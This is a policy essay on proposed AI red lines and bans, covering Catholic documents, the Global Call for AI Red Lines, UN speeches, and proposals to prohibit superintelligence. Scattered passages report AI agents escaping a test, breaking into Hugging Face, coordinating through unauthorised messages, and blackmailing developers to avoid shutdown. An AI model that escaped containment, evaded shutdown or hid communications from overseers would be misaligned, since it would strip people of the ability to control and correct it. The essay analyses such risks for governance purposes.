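According to the Rome Call's *The call*, the signatories want AI that does not have greater profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its "sole goal". A company can sign this and keep replacing workers if it also has another goal. Fortune (2020) expected critics to find the principles vague and impractical and to complain about the lack of enforcement. It also noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not joined. Nothing in the text seems to have prevented them from doing so.

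The Rome Call, which two large technology companies signed, prohibits very little. The 2025 appeal prohibits much more, and no company has signed it. Its broader prohibitions and its lack of company signatures probably help to explain each other, since a company that signed would be supporting a legal ban on some of the systems it might want to build.

### Prohibition and guidance in Catholic teaching

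Catholic moral theology has long distinguished acts that are always wrong from matters that people must judge with prudence. This is close to the distinction between a red line and a principle, and *Antiqua et nova* contains both kinds of statement.

The note is strictest about life, care and deception. Besides the rule on treatment decisions, it rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment when the choice is based mainly on cost or efficiency. It condemns surveillance that aims to exploit people or restrict their freedom, and it calls passing AI off as a person to commit fraud "a grave ethical violation". It repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. It also condemns putting AI in the place of God as idolatry, a much older prohibition that no secular text shares.

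The note gives guidance on work, education and the environment. AI should assist human judgement, not replace it, and teachers may use it prudently. More surprisingly, the note is also fairly mild on social scoring, where the UNESCO Recommendation, the EU's AI Act and the Rome appeal are all firmer. It insists that algorithms must not limit respect for human dignity, but on social scoring itself it quotes Francis's advice to "be cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms".

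The appeal also goes further than the note on its two boldest subjects, the legal status of AI and the building of AI that surpasses human intelligence. The note calls AI "a tool, not a person" but makes no demand about its legal status. It treats the risk to human survival as serious but misuse by malicious people as more pressing, and it doesn't oppose building AI that surpasses human intelligence.

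Pope Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching and carries more authority than a doctrinal note. Olah attended the presentation (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’*). In *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, the former US war crimes ambassador David Scheffer reads the letter as an attempt to shape AI rather than dismantle it. He highlights its demands for public oversight of data and technology, and for transparent supply chains and ethical checks to prevent new forms of slavery.

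These demands are mostly guidance, because governments and companies have to work out how much oversight is enough. The encyclical is stricter about war. Leo writes that "no algorithm can make a war morally acceptable," but he also asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI, which implies that some uses could satisfy them.

The encyclical probably disappointed anyone who hoped for a list of red lines like the appeal's. In The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026), Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute called it "more of a call to arms than a specific set of marching orders". Benanti, who had coordinated the appeal, defended the encyclical in *Nature*, calling it "a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf" in the passage that Zeale quotes.

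The encyclical did inspire a further declaration, on AI and nuclear weapons, which more than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates signed in Rome on 16 July 2026, according to Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026). Boersch had expected the appeal's working group to meet at the Vatican that week on the same subject. Religion Watch's *On/File* records that Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the vicar general of Rome, insisted on keeping questions of life and death under meaningful human control. This requirement is looser than item 4 because it allows a machine to take part in the decision. It would allow the defibrillator only if a doctor's judgement, made months before the shock, still counts as control.

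## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and its 2026 deadline

Ten days after the Rome appeal was presented, Maria Ressa, a journalist, Nobel Peace Prize laureate and signatory of that appeal, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York. The short open letter urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the call.

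*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), the launch announcement of 22 September, reports that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the actor Stephen Fry, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and senior people from the companies that red lines would restrict, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. No government has signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not signed as companies, but the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has.

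The letter says the red lines should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the deadline. The organisers' own plan for the end of 2026 was more modest. They hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution that would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers from willing states would launch treaty talks. Even if this plan had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate by the date the letter set for enforcement. The organisers chose such an early date because they expected dangerous abilities soon, citing a forecast with a median date of 2027 for AI systems that can copy themselves and spread across the internet.

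### The ten examples

The letter names no red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out at the launch. The campaign's explanatory notes give ten examples, six uses of AI and four behaviours by AI systems, but say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line.

| Example | What it would forbid | Existing text the campaign cites |
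|---|---|---|
| **Uses** | | |
| Nuclear command | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or make critical command decisions | US–Chinese understanding, 2024 |
| Autonomous weapons | Using weapons to kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None |
| Mass surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 |
| Impersonation | Deceiving users into thinking that an AI system is human | None |
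| Children's safety | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | None |
| Persuasion | Deploying systems that persuade better than human experts and manipulate large populations | None |
| **Behaviours** | | |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help to develop such weapons | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
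| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Beijing statement, 2024 |
| Termination | Developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately if control is lost | Universal Guidelines, 2018 |

Half of the examples are based on an existing text, but only the one on weapons of mass destruction is based on a binding one. Both weapons conventions require member states to stop people on their territory from making these weapons. A government could therefore argue that it already has a duty to act against a model that teaches someone to make nerve gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical convention, began listing ways people could misuse AI in this field in a March 2026 report.

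The texts behind the other four are weaker than the campaign suggests. The notes say UNESCO's Recommendation "explicitly calls for prohibiting" social scoring and mass surveillance, which overstates the force of a voluntary text. The nuclear example relies on a political understanding between two of the nine states with nuclear weapons. That example is probably the easiest of the ten to agree on, because few governments want a machine to make launch decisions.

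But the campaign could have cited EU law for some of the examples marked "none". The AI Act now bans systems for making child sexual abuse material and requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

The campaign's cyberattack example covers only the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents. Within a year, OpenAI agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. The example arguably doesn't apply to that case, because OpenAI never released the agents. The Beijing line does apply, because it covers what a system is able to do.

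The termination example improves on the Universal Guidelines, whose duty to shut a system down may begin too late. The campaign's version allows a system to be built only if it can be shut down. Read strictly, this could rule out open-weight models, because a developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it either reads the example more loosely or relies on the fact that signing doesn't commit it to any example.

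### How the red lines would work

The organisers want any treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, verification methods that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body set up by the member states.

The ban on unapproved copying would work roughly as follows. Each member state would write the ban into national law and create a regulator with the power to license advanced AI systems, order safety audits and impose severe penalties. A developer would need a licence before selling a new model. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write a standard test for self-copying and use it to check models from any company or country. If a model failed, the regulator would presumably have to refuse the licence, and the international body would know if the regulator granted it anyway.

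The organisers think that an existing network of government AI safety institutes could do part of the verification. These institutes have technical staff and experience of testing models, but the network is a poor substitute for the IAEA. IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements that bind the host state, while the network has no comparable right to enter a company's offices or examine an unreleased model. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

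### What the treaty precedents have in common with AI

The campaign cites eight earlier agreements to show that such an agreement is possible. Rival powers negotiated several of them during the Cold War. The eight vary greatly in how relevant they are to AI, mostly because inspectors can count some things much more easily than others.

Nuclear material is among the easiest to monitor. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and making either requires a large industrial plant, so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 the IAEA can compare what enters a plant with what leaves. AI has a partial equivalent in the training of frontier models, which takes many thousands of advanced chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could count those chips. But somebody can copy a finished model in hours and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium.

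The most impressive figure on the campaign's list comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. For AI, destruction would mean deleting every copy of a model, and no inspector could confirm that the last one was gone. The convention's routine inspections of ordinary chemical factories are a better precedent. Like AI companies, many of these factories make products with both peaceful and military uses, and their owners worry about trade secrets. The convention has confidentiality rules to protect those secrets, which is some evidence that inspections and commercial secrecy can coexist.

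AI is most like biology. Germs copy themselves, so a tiny sample can replace a destroyed stockpile, and much of the equipment in a weapons laboratory can also make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards.

The campaign cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 for a different reason. Medium-sized countries and campaigners achieved it even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Mines are easy to count and destroy, and a country that clears its own fields is safer even if its neighbours don't. A country with no frontier developers gains much less from banning dangerous models, because a system that escapes abroad can still reach its hospitals and banks. But some medium-sized countries do have leverage, such as the Netherlands, Japan and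 South Korea, which supply machines, materials and memory that AI chipmakers can't easily replace. The Mine Ban Treaty has also weakened, as several European members near Russia have left it since 2025.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, probably worked best. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop replacements. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. No instrument can detect a forbidden AI model from another continent. Trade restrictions could work for AI, especially for chips, but only if the countries that make the chips support them.

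The UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 is an odd choice of precedent. Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, and France and Germany had proposed a binding treaty against it. The talks failed because some states also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research and others refused. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which 34 states voted against. A treaty on self-replicating AI could fail the same way if some governments insist that it also ban surveillance or military uses of AI.

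None of these precedents supports the timetable. The Mine Ban Treaty was exceptionally quick, but it still took about 14 months to get from the conference that started the process to the signing ceremony, and more than another year to enter into force. It had one simple prohibition and no inspectorate. The Global Call gave governments 15 months to choose the prohibitions, agree on definitions and have enforcement running.

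### The London meeting and the later workshops

The campaign's most detailed attempt at drafting came from the closed meeting of December 2025, which was in London despite being part of a series called the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society published the results in February 2026. The report groups them into seven domains and stresses that the draft lines had notable support but not full consensus. The main ones were:

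- **Manipulation and children's safety:** no system may encourage self-harm or generate child sexual abuse material. Companies may not release a system that can shift beliefs or create romantic attachments on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy.
- **Loss of control:** no system may update its own weights in real time, use large financial or cloud computing services, or coordinate with other systems through hidden messages.
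- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** no system may give instructions that help someone to develop them.
- **Cyberattacks:** no company may deploy a model that can hide messages inside ordinary-looking output, and models without a rigorous security audit must stay away from sensitive national data.
- **Critical infrastructure:** AI may recommend actions in power grids, water systems and financial markets, but a person must carry them out or approve them.
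- **Autonomous weapons and military escalation:** no system may select or attack people without meaningful human control, and none may be able to launch a nuclear weapon by itself.
- **Human rights and justice:** no system may decide criminal sentences or monitor people for their political beliefs, and people must be able to challenge AI decisions that affect their lives.

Several of these lines are clear but far too broad. Coding agents routinely rent cloud computers, so the ban on cloud services would make much of today's software development illegal. An AI controller can prevent a blackout by disconnecting a damaged power line within a fraction of a second, too fast for an engineer to approve the step. The lines would need an exception for such cases, similar to the one the Rome appeal needs for defibrillators.

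The cyber lines have the opposite problem, because neither forbids an AI system to attack anything. The ban on hidden messages came closer to covering what happened the following July, when OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. But the participants had in mind messages disguised as something else, and the published accounts of the break-in describe agents that simply wrote to one another. A ban on all unauthorised communication between agents would have covered this, and testers could check compliance with it more easily.

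The participants also expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions by arguing that winning the AI race serves everyone. They thought supervisors could easily end up approving whatever a military system recommends, and that an inspector would struggle to distinguish this from real control. Several preferred to have courts apply the existing conventions on weapons of mass destruction to AI, because new negotiations might produce something weaker.

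They discussed a market of licensed private certifiers for verification. A government would set the acceptable level of risk, the certifiers would test models against it, and a developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. Product safety testing already works somewhat like this. One weakness is that certifiers have a reason to be lenient if developers can choose and pay them.

The campaign organised six workshops in five countries: the London meeting, two in Paris, and one each in New York, Singapore and Delhi. It reports that the same six domains came up independently at each workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This list omits two of the London meeting's domains, critical infrastructure and human rights.

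The agreement may be less impressive than it sounds, because one campaign convened all the workshops and many participants had presumably read its published examples, which cover most of the same domains. People can also agree on a domain without agreeing on a red line. Everyone in London wanted to protect children, for example, but some participants favoured strict bans, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's freedom of expression. According to a United Nations press release, Secretary-General António Guterres has called for something narrower, an AI Child Safety Pledge under which no company should let its AI generate sexual images of children or release a system that children can reach without first running child-specific safety tests on it.

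### Volker Türk's call for red lines

The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, took up the idea in a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. According to *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, from the UN Office at Geneva (UNOG), he asked countries that host AI and those in its supply chains "to come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification. This group is much smaller than the whole UN membership and includes the countries with leverage over chips.

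Türk also gave an example of where a line might lie, describing AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, as "AI that is too powerful", according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). By that standard, OpenAI had already built such a system. Türk named no model, but a spokesperson for the UN human rights office referred to the Hugging Face break-in when explaining the speech, according to *UN rights chief warns AI could pose existential threat* (Farge, 2026).

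An open letter a week later was more specific. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* lists its demands, which include mandatory reports of serious incidents and an independent body that could investigate them immediately with full access. Another demand is that companies limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, which is a conditional prohibition. Türk also agreed with the Rome drafters that AI systems should not have legal personality. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies pace their progress and accept outside evaluation. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) reports that Türk welcomed this but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

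The office can publish reports and pressure governments and companies, but can't make them comply. It has especially little influence in Washington. The Trump administration withdrew from the work of the Human Rights Council in 2025 and, like Russia, opposed Türk's second term.

### Objections to the campaign

The most obvious objection is that the letter leaves every hard decision to governments: choosing the red lines, defining them, working out how to detect breaches and setting the penalties. The organisers reply that this is deliberate, because precise definitions have to come from talks between scientists and diplomats. A vague letter also attracts more signatories. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed because "we have let too much slide", although he had doubts about the letter's account of current models and the claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human abilities. A letter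 that banned self-improving AI outright might have lost the signatories who work at OpenAI. Attracting signatories was a good reason to leave the details out in September 2025, but it is a weaker one after more than a year of workshops, when a campaign could be expected to back at least one or two fully worked-out red lines.

A second worry is that the red lines would be too permissive. The organisers describe them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and see this as an advantage. But if every state has to agree, the least willing one decides how strict the rule is. Governments with large surveillance programmes would accept a ban on mass surveillance only if its definition excluded their own programmes. Companies could then cite the treaty as proof that anything it doesn't ban is acceptable.

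The organisers respond that a "coalition of the willing" could start without the others, perhaps with the countries that already cooperate on AI through the G7. Such a coalition could agree on stricter lines, but without the United States and China it would leave out most of the leading developers. It could still influence those developers, who want to sell abroad, if its members refused to buy or allow models that cross the lines.

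Syria shows what can happen when somebody crosses a red line. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons there a red line. The following year a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States did not strike. A credible threat of force led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up the stockpile that it declared. Once the threat was no longer credible, the line stopped protecting anyone, and Syrian forces used chemical weapons again.

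The campaign accepts the point, and many of the London participants said that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical verification. In its notes, the campaign proposes severe penalties for companies under national law, but it does not say what should happen to a state that refuses to join, or that joins and protects a company that breaks the rules. To address this, the Beijing scientists had suggested making access to global markets depend on having the rules in place.

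Rather than wait for an ambitious treaty, the participants wanted governments to write red lines into public purchasing, financing and the rules for particular industries, and to hold companies to the limits in their own safety policies. A ministry needs no one else's permission to refuse to buy from a developer that lacks an independent safety audit. This is sensible advice, but it is also an admission by one of the campaign's organisers, within five months of the launch, that governments were likely to avoid the kind of binding agreement the letter demands.

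### The deadline in December 2026

Governments have not reached the agreement. At the end of July 2026, the campaign's website still gave the end of the year as the deadline. It reported workshops, contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and growing interest, but no agreed red line. It still listed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance as an upcoming opportunity, although the dialogue had taken place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The organisers had hoped the dialogue would end with a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. Two months later, Türk asked the Human Rights Council, "where is the action?"

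In September, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety rules for advanced AI. This group was the nearest thing to the coalition the organisers wanted. Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI. Žiadajú záväzné bezpečnostné pravidlá* reports that the leaders asked for mandatory testing and independent checks, and suggested considering an international oversight institution. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join them.

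On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and work toward a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The last event on the London participants' calendar is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is in May 2027.

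## Calls to prohibit superintelligence until conditions are met

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opened for signature in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in".

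In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the AI blogger thezvi counted 32,214 signatories soon after the launch. The statement's website showed 71,390 on 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, as they had in Beijing and Rome. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers included conservatives like Bannon to appeal to Trump's movement.

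The institute released a US poll at the same time. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It also reports that 73 per cent supported robust regulation of AI and only 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5 per cent figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95 per cent presumably include people with no opinion and people who want fast progress under some rules. The relevant figure for the statement is the 64 per cent, which is still a large majority.

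### Earlier wording in Rome and in 2023

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Rome appeal, September 2025 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | AI labs | World leaders, among others | Nobody named |
| What should stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until there is scientific consensus and "clear and broad public consent" | Until there is scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" |

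The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an open letter about models that labs were about to train, published when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) specifies that the six-month pause would not cover all AI research or systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people had signed by the time the six months ended, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but the labs had kept training. One of the signatories, Elon Musk, started a new AI company, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

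The 2023 letter had a more practical target than the 2025 statement, since a lab has some idea whether its next model will beat GPT-4. The letter's weakness was its six-month limit, which could expire without anyone having made the next system safer. A ban with conditions for lifting it lasts until someone meets them.

thezvi saw another advantage in the newer wording. People who believe that superintelligence is many years away can support the ban at little cost, because a reasonable version of it would barely affect AI development until then. This argument has aged quickly. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had signed a letter which warned that those companies might be close to automating AI research.

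The Rome appeal's clause is nearly the same as the statement's, which isn't surprising, since Tegmark helped draft the appeal. But the appeal's "consent" is a better word than the statement's "buy-in". Consent implies that somebody asks the public and accepts a refusal, whereas a company could get buy-in through advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers colleagues there saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI", meaning AI that matches people in all areas, or people would not let them build it.

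### Who decides when the conditions are met?

The statement doesn't say who decides whether its conditions have been met. For the scientific condition, governments could survey researchers, or ask national academies or the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI for a finding. With any of these options, it would be hard to choose the experts, because many of the people who know most about advanced models work for companies that hope to build superintelligence. Including them would create a conflict of interest, but much of the expertise would be lost without them.

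Somebody would also have to define how much agreement counts as "broad". In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. If that share fell to 5 per cent, most people would call that level of agreement a consensus in another science, but one researcher in twenty would still put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more.

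The statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will" be built safely. A later declaration from the same institute says "can" instead, which is a much easier condition to meet. Scientists could agree on "can" if there were a sound method, but to agree on "will" they would also have to trust the developer, its security against theft, and probably its rivals.

Requiring public buy-in means deciding whose buy-in counts. The institute polled Americans, although a superintelligence would affect everyone. A vote in each national legislature might be a workable substitute for a world referendum, but it doesn't settle what happens if the United States votes yes and India votes no.

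Some critics think the conditions make the ban permanent. A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, objected to "until proven safe" because it was unclear how existing research could continue under such a rule. Ball would have stayed silent if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Kokotajlo was surprised, since the drafters had probably meant the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

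The ban could end only if scientists were willing to extrapolate from systems weaker than superintelligence, as engineers do from scale models. If they insisted on direct tests, the ban would be permanent, because running those tests would violate it. One signatory, thezvi, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for a very low risk.

Russell described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Drug companies face a similar demand, but they know which trials to run and which agency will judge them. Without established tests and a regulator for superintelligence, the requirement would in practice prohibit it for an unknown period.

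### Why the ban has to cover development

A law that exempts research, as the EU's AI Act does, would let a company train a superintelligence and keep it in its own laboratory.

Waiting until release to prohibit superintelligence would probably be too late. The Hugging Face break-in came mostly from an internal model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and a more capable system could do far worse during testing. Someone could also steal a copy of the finished model, and its owner would be under enormous pressure to use something so valuable.

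A prohibition is also easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists. Inspectors can look for the chips that train a leading model, but running a finished model can take far fewer chips. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use computers as well as how they train AI, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

Banning development is difficult because nobody knows in advance what a training run will produce. A law therefore has to restrict something measurable beforehand, such as computing power, or some kinds of research.

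### What a working ban would need

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out such a law in detail and presented it at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Their agreement would start with the United States and China and would sort training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations:

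- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and several existing models already exceed it. Training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

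Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption and reports from whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of the visits.

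A small secret cluster within the chip limit could easily avoid the approval process, but it would struggle to break the ban itself. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically uses perhaps half of that. At that rate, sixteen hidden chips would need roughly two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24.

Better algorithms would slowly undo this. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^24-operation model after a little over four years with only 10^22 operations, the level below which nobody checks. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

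The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The proposal acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It argues that enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

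The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions on countries that refuse to join. It could then escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project, presumably including sabotage and, as a last resort, force.

The restrictions would last for as long as necessary, possibly decades. Suggested conditions for lifting them include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions are more concrete than those in the public statement, but none requires consulting the public. An executive council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as initial members.

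Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up useful AI abilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that governments lacked the political will for it, and suggest starting with measures such as transparency and confidence-building.

They wrote in late 2025 that the plan would probably be enough if governments acted soon. The plan assumed that progress could be stopped before AI systems were able to automate AI research, which now looks doubtful. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in June 2026, according to which Claude models were already writing most of the new code in the company's codebase. If existing models can do much of the work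 of building better ones, limiting training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people use the models they already have.

### Defining the target

Ball argued that the statement was pleasant to sign only because it left out the details, and that any real policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to implement.

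Both positions have merit, since a campaign can begin before superintelligence is defined, but a criminal law needs a definition. A legislature that sets the minimum working age at fifteen when it should be sixteen can correct the mistake later, but if it sets the threshold for superintelligence slightly too high, the law might allow the system it was meant to prevent.

Two bills from September 2026 show how hard it is to draft such a ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposal, defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. It would ban any AI system that can seriously damage British security by neutralising, displacing or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

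This definition focuses on the danger and avoids arguments about what intelligence is. But it might cover a specialised hacking tool that could shut down police computers, and it would leave out a system that surpassed every scientist without threatening the state. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets the definition.

ControlAI's draft law would restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence. It lists four skills as warning signs: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Deliberately working to automate AI research would be a crime in itself, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A defendant charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, which makes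 this clause a red line in the strict sense.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which ordinary chatbots arguably do already. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, more narrowly requires the AI to exceed human performance across "most domains". Both definitions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

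The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and separately impose a temporary pause. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department had a review process running. The ban would also cover systems that show warning signs, such as evading shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks (HK01, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, 2026). OpenAI's agents would probably have met that description in July. Individuals who violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that did.

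When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats have since won both chambers, but the bill was still in committee in November and will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

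### Lost benefits, rivals and state power

Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter. Its supporters deny this. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says people want powerful tools for science and medicine and don't need machines designed to replace them. Krishnan's description of the statement is wrong, because the signatories want to ban only one kind of system. It fits the MIRI agreement much better. That agreement would stop all new training above a scale that companies passed some time ago, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. But if a general system could find a cure that specialised tools would miss, patients would die waiting for it, and supporters of a ban have to argue that the risk justifies those deaths.

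A country or company that breaks a ban could also gain an advantage over those that follow it. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban in only one country would have this problem, and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a superintelligence would threaten every nation, including the one that built it. An American ban should therefore come with agreements and policies to prevent development elsewhere.

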